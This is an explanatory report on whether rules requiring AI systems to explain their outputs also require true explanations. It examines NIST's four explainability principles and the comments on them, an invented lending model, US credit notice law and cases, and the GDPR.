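# Is it enough for an AI system to be able to explain itself? Explanation requirements and the danger of incorrect explanations

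## What does it mean to require an AI system to explain itself?

An explanation requirement is a law, standard or policy that obliges an AI system, or the organisation that uses it, to give reasons for the system's outputs. Outputs can include loan decisions, medical diagnoses, film recommendations and routes for self-driving cars. The research field that tries to supply these reasons is called explainable AI, or XAI.

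People have wanted explanations from AI systems for about as long as those systems have made decisions that affect them. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) cites MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s that already had a significant explanation component. MYCIN worked from rules that people had written, so a programmer could look up which rules had produced a given answer. Developers fit most current models to data instead, and the resulting arithmetic can predict very well but is far too complex for anyone to follow. A common remedy is a post-hoc explanation, which usually comes from a second program that probes the model from outside after it has produced its output. Martens and colleagues see some irony in adding another technical layer to explain an opaque one. Because one program makes the decision and another explains it, the explanation can misstate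 the reasons for the decision. A rule that requires explanations but sets no standard for them would therefore allow incorrect ones.

### Who wants reasons, and for what

In August 2020 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced draft principles for explainable AI and used the example of a loan to show why people need different explanations. A software designer wants to know how the system reached its decision in order to improve the system. The applicant wants to know why the lender turned her down or, if it approved her, how to keep her good credit rating.

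Medicine has a similar split. A clinician who receives a high-risk alert has to decide quickly whether to step in. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) describes the clinician's goal as understanding the prediction well enough to make that choice. It also warns that a design centred on the clinician can easily leave out the patient, whom the decision affects most. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025), which examines a hospital system under the EU's AI Act, adds that clinicians need explanations so they can question a prediction instead of just accepting it.

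Other people want explanations so they can check a system or its decisions. A regulator may ask whether a system meets the rules that apply to it. An applicant's lawyer has much the same interest in a single case. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) showed experts explanations of an automated credit decision and asked whether the applicant could use them to contest the decision and to verify that it was lawful and fair.

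The companies that build and sell AI systems have their own aims. Martens and colleagues list five purposes of explanation: winning acceptance for a system, justifying individual decisions, exposing faulty reasoning so that someone can correct it, improving the model, and helping everyone involved learn over the long term. Winning acceptance differs from the others because a false explanation can achieve it, at least until somebody finds out. A false explanation cannot help anyone correct faulty reasoning, for example.

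The little evidence available suggests that people who produce explanations rarely have a legal requirement in mind. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had worked with explanation methods and let them name several goals. Of these, 58.8% named understanding patterns in data, 58.8% named enhancing trust, and 52.9% named debugging. Only three people (8.8%) named compliance with regulations. The sample is small, and they acknowledge that people who found explanations useful may have been more likely to answer. Still, the survey suggests that a company facing an explanation requirement will often use a tool that its makers designed for another purpose.

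### NIST's four principles

NIST published the final version of its principles a year after the draft. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, set them out as follows:

- Explanation: a system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or its processes.
- Meaningful: the people for whom the explanation is intended can understand it.
- Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output, or the process that led to it.
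- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions for which its designers built it, and only when its confidence in an output is high enough.

The principles are voluntary guidance, so any legal duty to give reasons, or to give true ones, has to come from elsewhere. *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*, Tabassi's testimony to the US Congress on behalf of NIST, describes the institute as a "non-regulatory agency" and its AI Risk Management Framework as voluntary. That framework, which NIST released in 2023, refers readers to the four principles for help with explaining individual predictions. Phillips and colleagues also apply the principles only to systems that are intended or required to be explainable, and accept that many systems may not need explanations.

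The report is useful here because it clearly separates having an explanation from having a good one. Phillips and colleagues write that the first principle alone is "independent of whether the explanation is correct, informative, or intelligible". They defined it broadly so that it would fit many kinds of system, and left quality to the other principles. It is disputed whether a rule-maker can safely adopt the first principle alone. Even with the second principle added, a system can give reasons that its readers fully understand but that are false, and only the explanation accuracy principle rules that out.

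An explanation can fail by lacking any of the three qualities in that quotation. A correct explanation reflects how or why the system produced its output. This report uses the term "accurate" for such an explanation, while research papers mostly use "faithful". An intelligible explanation is one that its intended reader can understand. An informative explanation gives its reader enough to act on the output, check it or contest it. Informativeness is easy to overlook because NIST includes it in the meaningful and explanation accuracy principles rather than giving it a separate one. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that an explanation can be correct yet too coarse to provide any insight.

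In software engineering, *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) makes a similar division. It lists separate requirements that a system be able to produce an explanation, that the explanation be understandable, and that it be correct. It uses "goodness" only for explanations that are correct and measurably help the reader understand.

### A lender's model

A small invented example makes the differences concrete. A lender scores each applicant with this formula:

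score = 10 × (years of credit history) − 30 (if the applicant moved home within the last year)

The lender approves anyone who scores 40 or more. Income does not appear in the formula.

An applicant has five years of credit history and has just moved. She scores 50 − 30 = 20, and the lender refuses her.

The model is far simpler than a real one, but its elements are realistic. The sample credit refusal notice in the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Appendix C to Part 1002* includes both "Length of residence" and "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested" among the reasons a lender can tick. Real credit scores can also leave out income. According to myFICO, the consumer site of the credit-scoring company FICO, income plays no part in a FICO score, although a lender may consider it separately.

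Suppose the lender must now give the applicant a reason. Here are four it might send:

| Explanation | Accurate? | Intelligible to her? | Informative to her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Your score was below 40" | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Feature 17 contributed −30" | Yes | No | No |
| "Your income is too low" | No | Yes | No, though it seems to be |
| "You moved within the last year" | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All four would satisfy a rule that asked only for a reason. They leave her in very different positions.

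A loan applicant who is told "your score was below 40" learns only that she fell short, which the refusal had already made clear. She could pay off a debt, try another lender or wait, but she has no way to choose. She will qualify if she stays at her address for a year, but she would do so only by luck, because the explanation didn't tell her that.

"Feature 17 contributed −30" is no use to her unless she can find out what feature 17 is. It may be the best of the four for the lender's developer, who has the list of features, because it identifies the input and its exact weight. Intelligibility depends on the reader, so a rule that requires an intelligible explanation has to specify who must be able to understand it.

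The harmful explanation is "Your income is too low." Because it is clear and points to a remedy, she acts on it. She negotiates a pay rise, applies again three months later and scores 20 again. The outcome could be worse if she instead moves to another city for a better-paid job and applies a year after the first refusal. She would then have six years of history but a recent move, so she would score 60 − 30 = 30 and the lender would refuse her again. If she had ignored the letter and stayed where she was, she would have scored 60.

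If the lender tells her "You moved within the last year," she can reach that result on purpose. She stays put, her history grows to six years, the deduction lapses, and she passes with 60. She can also catch a mistake by the lender. If she has lived at the same address for years and a clerk mistyped a date, she will see the error at once and can contest the refusal. A letter about income would lead her to check her payslips instead.

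The accurate and useful explanation is not the only true one. With seven years of history she would have scored 70 − 30 = 40 and passed despite the move, so the lender could truthfully have told her that her credit history was too short to offset it. Both explanations can be put as counterfactuals, which state what would have had to differ for the output to change. She would have passed with no recent move, or with two more years of history. Martens and colleagues note that a single decision can have several satisfactory explanations. An accurate explanation can also be incomplete. "You moved within the last year" leaves out the size of the deduction and the pass mark, and Phillips and colleagues allow for such simplification because a full account of the process may be useful only to experts. Requiring accuracy therefore rules out the reason about income but leaves the lender some choice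 about which true reason to give and how much detail to include.

### A right decision can come with a wrong reason

Phillips and colleagues distinguish explanation accuracy from decision accuracy, which is whether the output itself is right. If the applicant would have repaid the loan, the lender's refusal was a mistake, and "you moved within the last year" is an accurate explanation of that mistake. If she would have defaulted, the refusal was right, but "your income is too low" is still a false account of how the lender reached it.

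Evidence that a system's decisions are accurate therefore does not show that its explanations are accurate, or vice versa. A lender could show that its model predicts defaults extremely well without showing that its refusal letters explain the model's decisions correctly. When NIST published the report by Phillips and colleagues, there were standard measures of decision accuracy, but researchers were still developing measures for explanations.

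Martens and colleagues observe that "why did the system deny me credit" and "why am I not credit-worthy" are different questions, and that even data scientists with experience in causal inference have trouble keeping them apart. The first is about the model and the second is about the world. Suppose the applicant's income really is so modest that the loan would strain her. "Your income is too low" is then a fair comment on her finances but a false explanation of the refusal, because she would have received the same score on ten times the salary. She will naturally check the statement against her own bank balance, though, and find that it fits.

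Researchers call an explanation of this kind plausible. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning. An explanation can have either without the other. One of their examples is a text generator that developers train on written explanations and attach to a model to explain its decisions. The training rewards text that resembles a good explanation, but does not guarantee that the text matches what the model did. They also imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. They suggest that this may be the worst case of all if the explanation is unfaithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*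 (2026) makes the same point about current language models, that a fluent, coherent and persuasive explanation can fail to capture the computations that influenced the output.

In the lender's case, the false explanation is even more plausible than the true one. Most people expect lenders to care about income, so a letter giving low income as the reason won't surprise them, while a deduction of 30 points for moving house sounds arbitrary and may prompt a complaint. A lender that wants to avoid complaints therefore has some reason to prefer the false letter. Martens and colleagues describe almost exactly this abuse. In their example, a company fits a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the complex one, and uses it to attribute a refusal to insufficient income, when income had no effect on the real system's output.

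Anyone who has the lender's formula can detect the false letter in seconds, but the applicant does not have it, and for most modern models nobody has anything so easy to read. Even specialists struggle to check explanations. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 44.1% of respondents said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a difficulty in their work, and 23.5% had either not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it.

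## Does the ability to produce an explanation satisfy the requirement?

The ability to produce an explanation satisfies NIST's explanation principle, but not the four principles taken together. Suppose a lender's software explains every refusal with "Your income is too low." This meets the explanation principle, which only requires that the system supply explanations. If the explanation is false, that violates only the explanation accuracy principle. NIST acknowledged this from the start, although its August 2020 wording left readers unsure what it was asking for.

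### What the 2020 draft asked for

In the draft, NIST wrote that the explanation principle "obligates" AI systems to supply evidence or reasons for every output, but then added that the principle "merely states that a system is capable of providing an explanation". A lender would have to give a reason for every refusal to meet the first requirement, but could meet the second by having software that can write reasons, even if it left that software switched off.

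Readers took the passage both ways. Suzuki (2020), commenting for BlackBerry, quoted the sentence about obligation and objected that it was too restrictive to apply to all AI systems. The law firm Wiley wrote in *Can AI Explain Itself?* that systems should be "capable of delivering" reasons for their outputs. The difference matters to an applicant waiting for a letter, but even under the stricter reading, every applicant could receive a false reason.

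Phillips and Przybocki (2020), both at NIST, had used the same clause about capability six months earlier, in February, in *Four Principles of Explainable AI as Applied to Biometrics*. They had added that the evidence need not "be correct, informative, or even make sense". Their example is a bank's system that compares a caller's voice with a stored sample and returns true or false. To meet the explanation principle, the system must attach some reasoning, which could be a confidence score, a set of technical statistics, or a rule such as the caller having used up her attempts. They expected that meeting the principle "should be straightforward", because it sets no standard for the content or quality of that reasoning.

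The same bank would find the other principles much harder. A customer locked out of his account and a bank investigating a fraud report want different amounts of detail, so an explanation that suits one may not suit the other. On accuracy, the NIST scientists Phillips and Przybocki wrote that the explanation "must be proven via measurement to represent the reasoning for the decision". They said that this posed new challenges for the best systems of the time and that solving them was not their goal.

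Phillips and Przybocki also described how an incorrect explanation can go unnoticed. Suppose a vision system correctly reports that an object on the road is a car. If it explains that the object has two legs and three wings, anybody can see that something is wrong. If it explains that the object is the right size and has four wheels, nobody will object, even if the system really answered "car" because the object looked like a model of car in its training images. In that case the explanation describes the car correctly but misrepresents the system's reasoning. It still meets the requirements that the system give an explanation and that people understand it. Phillips and Przybocki concluded that requiring explanations that users understand does "not mandate that a system delivers accurate explanations", so the explanation accuracy principle adds that requirement.

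The short list of principles near the start of their paper defines explanation accuracy as giving explanations that are "understandable, meaningful, and acceptable to individual users", which is closer to a definition of plausibility. The discussion that follows defines it correctly, so this is presumably a drafting slip. Still, anyone who copied the list and skipped the discussion would have adopted a principle called "explanation accuracy" that a convincing but false explanation could satisfy.

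### What the commenters objected to

NIST took comments on the draft until 15 October 2020. *Comments Received on Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* lists the responses from software companies, a US Army arsenal, private individuals and others. Several responses criticised the explanation principle.

Boggs (2020), writing for the defence contractor Leidos, found the requirement "rather weak" because it amounted to a yes/no attribute: a system explains its decisions or it doesn't. Boggs suggested expanding it into something like "completeness", the extent to which a system explains its decisions. Such a scale would distinguish a letter that said only "Your score was below 40" from one that also gave the deduction for moving house, but it would not reliably catch a false letter. The lender's formula does not include income, so "Your income is too low" would explain none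 of the refusal, however much detail the lender added. Yet the lender could expand that sentence into a full page, with the applicant's salary, the average salary of successful applicants and the size of the shortfall, and anyone grading letters by their level of detail would give it a high mark.

Datta, Sen and Gopinath (2020), who worked for the AI company Truera, commented that the explanation pillar missed some nuances of explanation quality, such as accuracy. NIST could fairly reply that accuracy had its own principle. But the comment suggests that even specialists expect the word "explanation" to include some standard of quality.

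Haga and Vickers (2020), of the Institute for Defense Analyses, thought it was confusing to call one principle "Explanation" when all four concern explanations. They proposed "Supporting evidence" or "Evidence production" instead. *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (2021), which proposes a way of scoring AI systems, lists the principle as "Evidence". That name also has a drawback, because people usually take evidence to bear on whether a claim is true, and the principle doesn't guarantee truth.

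Haga and Vickers pointed out that a lay reader would take a "meaningful" explanation to be accurate as well, whereas NIST used the word only to describe whether users understand the explanation. They wanted a name like "user understanding". An official who asks a supplier for "meaningful explanations" probably believes she has asked for true ones, but NIST's definitions don't require a meaningful explanation to be true.

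Hadjimichael (2020), in *MITRE Response to NIST Call for Comments*, asked what properties an explanation has apart from being meaningful and accurate. It is hard to name any, because without those two an explanation is just some text or a number that comes with the output. A random number printed beside each refusal might qualify, or it might not, since it is not evidence of anything. The answer depends on what "evidence, support, or reasoning" means, and Hadjimichael also asked NIST to define those terms and say whether they were synonyms. NIST's final report still defines an explanation using the same three terms, and adds only that the evidence, support or reasoning must be "related to" an output or process. A letter that falsely gives income as the reason for a refusal passes that test, because it is about the refusal.

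Patel (2020) raised a different problem, which would remain even if every explanation were true. In Patel's example, a self-driving car hits a pedestrian while avoiding another car. In the audit, the system reports that it swerved left to avoid a collision with the other car. Patel argued that this explanation meets all four principles, because it gives a reason that anyone can understand, it correctly reflects how the system chose its action, and the car was operating in conditions it was designed for. But the auditor still doesn't know why the car hit the pedestrian, and each possible fault needs a different repair. The programmers may have given avoiding cars a higher priority than avoiding pedestrians, the system may have calculated that it was less likely to hit the pedestrian than the car, or it may never have recognised the pedestrian at all.

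Phillips and colleagues offer a possible answer in NIST's final report, where they write that what counts as meaningful depends on the explanation's purpose and the question at hand. The auditor asked about the pedestrian, and the explanation doesn't address that question. But Phillips and colleagues also write that a system fulfils the meaningful principle if the intended recipient understands the explanation. The auditor understands this one, so Patel is right by that definition.

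Patel's remedy was an extra principle called "comprehensiveness", which would require an explanation to also show what information the system had and what it left out of its decision. This would be difficult to apply because a system ignores countless things, most of them rightly, and somebody has to decide beforehand which factors a driver ought to consider. It would be harder still if the car failed to detect the pedestrian, because its list of recognised objects would then contain no pedestrian to report as ignored. The auditor would know about the omission only because she already knew that someone had been hurt.

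Boggs gave a smaller example of a true explanation that is of little use. If an explanation is the smallest change to the input that would alter the output, the explanation for an image's classification might be a change to a single pixel. That would show how easily someone could fool the system, but very little about why it classified the image as it did. The explanation accuracy principle can exclude false explanations without ensuring that the true ones are useful.

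### What changed in 2021

In the final report, Phillips and colleagues dropped both the obligation and the clause about capability. Under the new explanation principle, a system is considered explainable only if it supplies evidence, support or reasoning. They also broadened how a system can do this, so that it now "delivers or contains" the evidence, which may concern its process as well as its outputs.

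The word "contains" makes sense for a model that people can read directly, such as a small decision tree or the lender's formula from the earlier example, because the model is its own explanation. But the formula helps the applicant only if she can see it. If the lender keeps it in a locked file, the system still contains an explanation of her refusal, even though she can't read it. The final text is therefore looser about who receives a reason than the draft, which used "obligates".

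Some other changes match commenters' requests. The draft defined an output as the result of a query, and Boggs pointed out that this left out autonomous vehicles. The final definition includes actions, so it clearly covers Patel's swerving car. The draft also required explanations to be understandable to "individual users", while the final version requires them to be understandable to the "intended consumer(s)", which is close to what Hadjimichael suggested. NIST did not rename the explanation principle or add completeness or comprehensiveness.

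A diagram in the final report presents an explanation as the first requirement and the other three principles as properties of that explanation. This arrangement works well for accuracy, since an explanation has to exist before anyone can check whether it is true. It works less well for knowledge limits. Hadjimichael had argued that this principle is a rule about when the system should operate, not a description of an explanation.

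NIST held the same position on the central point in 2020 and 2021, that a clear but false explanation meets both the explanation principle and the meaningful principle. Only one word changed. The February paper said that the explanation accuracy principle imposes "accuracy", while Phillips and colleagues say that it imposes "veracity", which is harder to mistake for decision accuracy.

The final report treats false explanations as a danger, in a section on risk that the draft lacked. Phillips and colleagues write that an explanation has to be both accurate and meaningful to be useful. In one of their examples, an algorithm advises an examiner on which parts of the face to use when comparing photographs, and an inaccurate explanation could lead the examiner to the wrong decision. In a court that uses an algorithm to predict whether a defendant may be arrested again, an inaccurate explanation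 could cause a miscarriage of justice. The risk is milder when nobody understands the explanation, because people will ignore it. Their comparison implies that a false explanation does more damage when it is clear, because people act on it.

The same section describes a risk to the organisation that supplies the explanations. One explanation may reveal little about how a system works, but someone who collects several could piece together a trade secret. A company therefore has a commercial reason to disclose as little as possible, and the explanation principle sets no minimum level of disclosure.

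NIST's draft said that the legal scholar Sandra Wachter and her colleagues argue that explanations "do need to meet" the accuracy property. Hadjimichael told NIST that the word "not" seemed to be missing, but the final report still omits it. The next sentence in the report supports Hadjimichael's reading, since it says that these scholars consider counterfactual explanations sufficient, and such explanations need not reveal how a system works. As printed, the passage makes these well-known scholars appear to agree with NIST that explanations must meet its accuracy principle, whereas adding "not" would make it say that they disagree.

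### Should anyone adopt the explanation principle alone?

There is a good argument for keeping the explanation principle as bare as it is, because this lets evaluators measure whether a system gives an explanation separately from whether the explanation is understandable and accurate. Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 applicants, each for one of ten reasons, and its software picks one of the ten at random as the explanation. All the applicants receive an explanation, and they all understand it because it is in plain English, but only about 100 of the explanations are accurate, by chance. Measured separately, the three qualities score 100%, 100% and about 10%, which shows that the problem is accuracy. A single score that averaged them would hide the problem, because it would be about 70%, which sounds tolerable.

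Systems engineers often list the ways a component can fail and work out the effects of each failure. Denno (2020) took this approach to explanation and observed that the failure modes of a system's "explanation capability" mirror NIST's four principles. Giving no explanation and giving a false one have different causes and consequences, so it is useful to name these failures separately.

A broad definition also allows very short explanations. Phillips and colleagues cite the American weather alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!", in which the first two words are the explanation. The alert omits the forecasters' reasons for issuing the warning, and it would score poorly on some measures of accuracy because it contains so little detail, but people near a tornado are better off with the short version. A fixed standard of detail in NIST's explanation principle might have excluded alerts like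 this one.

These arguments support defining the principles separately, but not using one without the others. A purchasing officer who writes "the system must be able to explain every output" into a tender has in effect adopted the explanation principle alone. The random letters would pass her acceptance test. She may well choose that wording because she can check compliance just by counting the letters. Lang, of the Information Technology Industry Council, warned NIST that using its attributes of explainability too early to test or certify products risked "a misplaced sense of confidence". That warning applied to the whole set, but the explanation principle is the easiest to reduce to a checklist item.

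NIST's text discourages such selective use but does not rule it out. Phillips and colleagues write that the principles "derive their strength when a system follows all four", and that a system is less valuable if its explanations are inaccurate. In the same section, they accept that practical needs will influence how the principles are "addressed (or dismissed)", a phrase that a supplier could quote if it wanted to drop the accuracy principle.

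The worry about selective adoption is based on the wording of the principles, and the documents that build on NIST's work only partly support it. *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* cites the four principles as a set. *SCITUS* (2026), which adapts NIST's AI Risk Management Framework for Canada, lists an "explanation capability" for administrative decisions by the federal government. It also calls for plain-language explanations for the people affected, models that people can read directly where performance allows, and documentation of each model's decision rules, which a reviewer could compare with the explanations. This is much more than the ability to produce an explanation, but having these features and documents doesn't show that a given explanation is true.

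Later documents can also omit the content of the principles. *Explainability in AI Policies* (2023), a review of policy in the EU, the US and the UK, makes this criticism of NIST's risk framework. According to the review, the framework gives only a coarse overview of the terminology, refers to NIST's earlier papers, sets no specific explanation requirements for particular users or contexts, and treats explainability only as something to evaluate. If that is right, an organisation could follow the framework conscientiously without reading the earlier papers and learn little about how a true explanation differs from one that is merely clear.

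### People give false reasons too

One objection to demanding accurate explanations from AI is that people can't reliably give them either. NIST included this comparison in both the draft and the final report. Phillips and colleagues point out that physicians, judges and forensic scientists make important decisions and have to give reasons for them, then review psychological research on how well people meet the four principles when they explain their own judgments.

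People easily produce explanations, but doing so can make their judgment worse. As people become expert at something, much of the skill becomes automatic and hard to put into words. Similarly, people are usually poor at detecting lies when they have to state outright whether someone is lying, but they can do better on tasks that draw out the judgment indirectly. Studies of forensic evidence also found that most types of explanation from forensic scientists mislead or confuse jurors.

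Phillips and colleagues conclude that people's explanations of their own decisions are "largely unreliable". In experiments on "choice blindness", a researcher secretly swaps the option a participant chose for one they rejected, then asks why they chose it. Many people don't notice the swap and give reasons for a choice they never made. One study that Phillips and colleagues cite did this with jam and tea. People also misreport which facial features they use to recognise someone, and a person can be very good at a task without being able to describe how they do it.

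Boggs praised this part of the draft and concluded from it that people apply a double standard when they expect AI to explain itself in ways that humans often can't. The point has some force, because a bank that drops a model over its doubtful explanations may hand the decisions to a loan officer whose explanations are also doubtful.

Other commenters thought the comparison misleading. The Future of Life Institute (2020), an AI-risk non-profit, accepted that human explanations could serve as a baseline, but not as the threshold for what is acceptable. It argued that the weaknesses of human explanations should not excuse similar faults in an AI system, and that even beating human performance would be the wrong standard. It asked NIST to say so wherever the draft called human performance a "benchmark". Phillips and colleagues kept that word in their conclusion without the qualification, although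 they acknowledge elsewhere that people disagree about whether machines should meet a higher standard.

The AI policy committee of IEEE-USA, the American arm of the engineers' association, wrote that NIST had relied on a narrow and unrepresentative set of studies, almost all of them showing that people fail to explain their decisions accurately (IEEE, 2020). The committee cited research on legal practice, human factors and expert decision-making in which people explain their decisions accurately in certain contexts and when they follow certain practices. It advised NIST to rewrite the section or remove it. Haga and Vickers also wanted the section removed. Failing that, they suggested a comparison with people whose job is to explain complicated things, such as teachers and journalists.

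The committee's criticism is fair when applied to the final report, whose section on accuracy cites nothing on the conditions under which people explain themselves well. But even if NIST's more pessimistic picture is correct, it doesn't justify relying on the explanation principle alone. A person who fluently explains why she chose a jam she had in fact rejected can give an explanation, and her case is clear evidence that this ability is no indication of accuracy.

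There is also a practical reason to ask more of a machine. Nobody can rerun a loan officer's decision with ten times the salary to see whether he would still refuse the applicant, but anyone with access to the lender's model can run that test in seconds and will find that the score stays at 20.

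## Do existing laws require the reasons to be true?

US credit law explicitly requires a lender that refuses someone credit to give reasons that accurately describe what it considered, and the applicant can sue if they are misleading. EU law mostly requires explanations to be clear and meaningful, although in 2025 the EU's highest court interpreted one provision as requiring something close to accuracy. South Korea's new AI law requires explanations only as far as they are technically feasible.

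### What a US lender must tell an applicant

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating, and added a duty to give reasons in 1976. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 1691. Scope of prohibition*, anyone who suffers "adverse action", such as a refusal or the loss of a credit line, can obtain from the lender a statement of reasons, called an adverse action notice. The statement meets the requirement "only if it contains the specific reasons for the adverse action taken".

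That sentence does not mention accuracy. Arguably it doesn't need to, because a false reason is not one of the reasons for the action taken. But a lender could reply that "specific" only means precise, and "Your income is $4,000 below our minimum" is very precise even if it is not why the lender refused. Regulation B, which implements the Act, weakens this argument by requiring the notice to "indicate the principal reason(s)". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the regulation, *Comment for 1002.9*, rules it out by requiring the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) concludes that the text and the purpose of these rules both require faithful reasons.

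Of the invented lender's four possible letters, Regulation B expressly rejects "Your score was below 40", because failing to reach a qualifying score does not count as a specific reason. "Feature 17 contributed −30" would almost certainly fail too, because it does not identify the factor. "Your income is too low" breaks the rules because the formula does not use income. "You moved within the last year" passes. The Senate report on the 1976 amendments includes almost the same example of a useful reason, a short residence in the area.

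The law requires less detail than that letter gives. A lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" would be enough. But it must disclose the real factor even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan, as with the commentary's example of "age of automobile". A lender therefore can't replace the real reason with a false one that sounds more plausible.

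The commentary also rules out reasons that accurately explain something other than the decision. If an applicant passes the lender's scoring model and a loan officer then turns her down, the notice must give the officer's reasons. The lender cannot give only the main factors behind her credit score from an outside agency, because its decision may have depended on something else.

Lenders have more freedom in choosing among true reasons. The commentary allows a lender to compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or for all applicants, and to report the factors where she fell furthest behind. The two comparisons can produce different reasons. Suppose the applicant gets 50 points for credit history and loses 30 for moving. If people who only just passed averaged 45 points for history and lost 5 for moving, she is ahead of them on history and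 25 points behind on moving, so the notice would give the move as the reason. If all applicants averaged 80 points for history and lost 6 for moving, she is 30 points behind them on history and 24 behind on moving, so credit history would come first. This lender could list both factors, but a lender whose model has hundreds of inputs needs a cut-off, and the commentary says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help.

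### What happens when a lender's reason is misleading

In 1980, Terry Fischl applied for $12,000 of credit to buy a BMW. General Motors Acceptance Corporation (GMAC) refused and sent him a form letter that gave the reason as "credit references are insufficient". The supervisor who refused him had actually objected that his credit history was too short and that he had never kept up monthly payments as large as those for the car.

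A trial court found for GMAC because its stated reason for rejecting Fischl's application resembled one on the official sample checklist. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision in *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation* (1983) and called the reason "misleading, or at best excessively vague". The letter had left Fischl unable to improve his application, correct mistakes or guard against discrimination. His credit report, for example, wrongly listed one of his two current jobs as a past one.

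Fischl learned GMAC's real reasons from two employees when he telephoned. The calls let him compare the letter with those reasons, though the court held that they did not make up for the letter's defects. If a model had made the decision, he might have telephoned and found that nobody knew the real reasons.

A lender that breaks the notice rules must compensate the applicant for her actual losses, and may also owe up to $10,000 in punitive damages under the U.S. Code's *§ 1691e. Civil liability*. The Fifth Circuit noted that actual losses can include mental anguish and harm to credit reputation. The applicant can win even if the refusal was lawful. In *Sayers v. General Motors Acceptance Corp* (1981), a federal court in Missouri found that GMAC had not discriminated against the applicant, but ruled for her because GMAC had violated the notice rules.

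One exception could matter for AI. According to the CFPB's text of Regulation B, a defective notice is not a violation if it "results from an inadvertent error". The regulation defines this as a mechanical, electronic or clerical error that the lender did not intend and that happened despite reasonable procedures to prevent it. A clerk's mistyped date fits easily, but it is less clear whether the exception covers explanation software that regularly names the wrong factor. The lender did not intend those errors, but if it never tested the software, it would have trouble showing that it had reasonable procedures.

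### The withdrawn guidance on complex algorithms

The CFPB applied these rules to AI in two circulars. The first, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), dealt with models so opaque that a lender cannot identify its reasons for refusing someone. It concluded that the law does not permit lenders to use such models, and that failing to understand their own methods is no defence. A note added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that a lender using them must be able to validate their accuracy, which "may not be possible with less interpretable models".

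In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024, first released in September 2023), the CFPB explained that a lender breaks the law if it ticks the closest reason on the sample form and that reason is inaccurate. In one example, an algorithm refuses an applicant because of her profession. The bureau thought "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" would probably be an unlawful reason to give, even if the lender believed her profession mattered because of her future earnings. In another, a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where he shops. "Purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender would have to give details such as the type of shop or goods.

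Neither circular is still in force. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both among the documents that the bureau withdrew on 12 May 2025.

The withdrawal had a limited legal effect because the circulars were policy statements that created no legal duties of their own. The bureau had based them on the Act, Regulation B and the regulation's commentary, all of which remain. The commentary still requires accurate reasons, forbids lenders from just ticking the closest factor, and has no exemption for complex models. But lenders no longer face an official statement that opacity is no excuse, or an official warning about unvalidated post-hoc explanations. A court could reach the same conclusions from the remaining text, though a lender's lawyers now have more room to argue against them. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) has published advice on how lawyers can keep using the withdrawn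 guidance in court.

The CFPB then amended Regulation B, with effect from 21 July 2026. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, lists three changes, none of which concerns the accuracy of notices. One change removes the "effects test", under which a neutral-looking practice could be unlawful because it disadvantaged a protected group. An applicant who is correctly told that a model marked her down for her postcode, for example, now has less chance of basing a discrimination claim on that fact.

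### A false reason from a government agency

US government agencies also have to give reasons for their decisions. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court considered a plan to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, said that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Internal documents showed that Ross had wanted the question since early in his tenure and that his staff had looked for another department to request it.

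The Court found the stated reason "contrived" and sent the decision back to the agency. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that "accepting contrived reasons would defeat the purpose of the enterprise", referring to the duty to explain. The government soon dropped the citizenship question. The Court had also held that the evidence before Ross could support a decision to ask it, but his decision failed because of the reason he gave.

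This ruling is hard to apply directly to AI because the Court was looking for pretext. It accepted that officials may have further reasons they don't mention, and it relied on evidence of what Ross and his staff had wanted. Explanation software has no motive to hide, and a lender that passes on its output may sincerely believe it. A court that looked only for pretext might therefore let a false explanation stand. The credit rules suit this case better because they compare the stated reason with the factors the lender actually scored, regardless of whether the lender was honest.

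### "Meaningful information" under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains no comparable sentence about accurate reasons. Articles 13 to 15 entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes important decisions about them entirely by automated means. Articles 13 and 14 apply when the company obtains a person's data, which is usually before it decides anything, so the company can give only a general description of the system. Article 15 lets the person ask later, including after a refusal. Article 12 requires the answer to be intelligible and in plain language.

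Article 22 of the GDPR restricts purely automated decisions. Where it allows them, people can usually demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Recital 71 adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Recitals help interpret an EU law but are not binding by themselves, so scholars argued for years about whether this right existed.

Early guidance from EU data protection authorities shows how little a lender might have to reveal. *The explanation dialogues* describes the authorities' example of a rejected loan application. They expected the lender to be able to explain the applicant's score and the rationale for it. But they also suggested telling her that scoring helps the lender make fair and responsible decisions, and that the lender regularly tests its methods. A lender could send both statements to every applicant without revealing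 why it had refused any of them.

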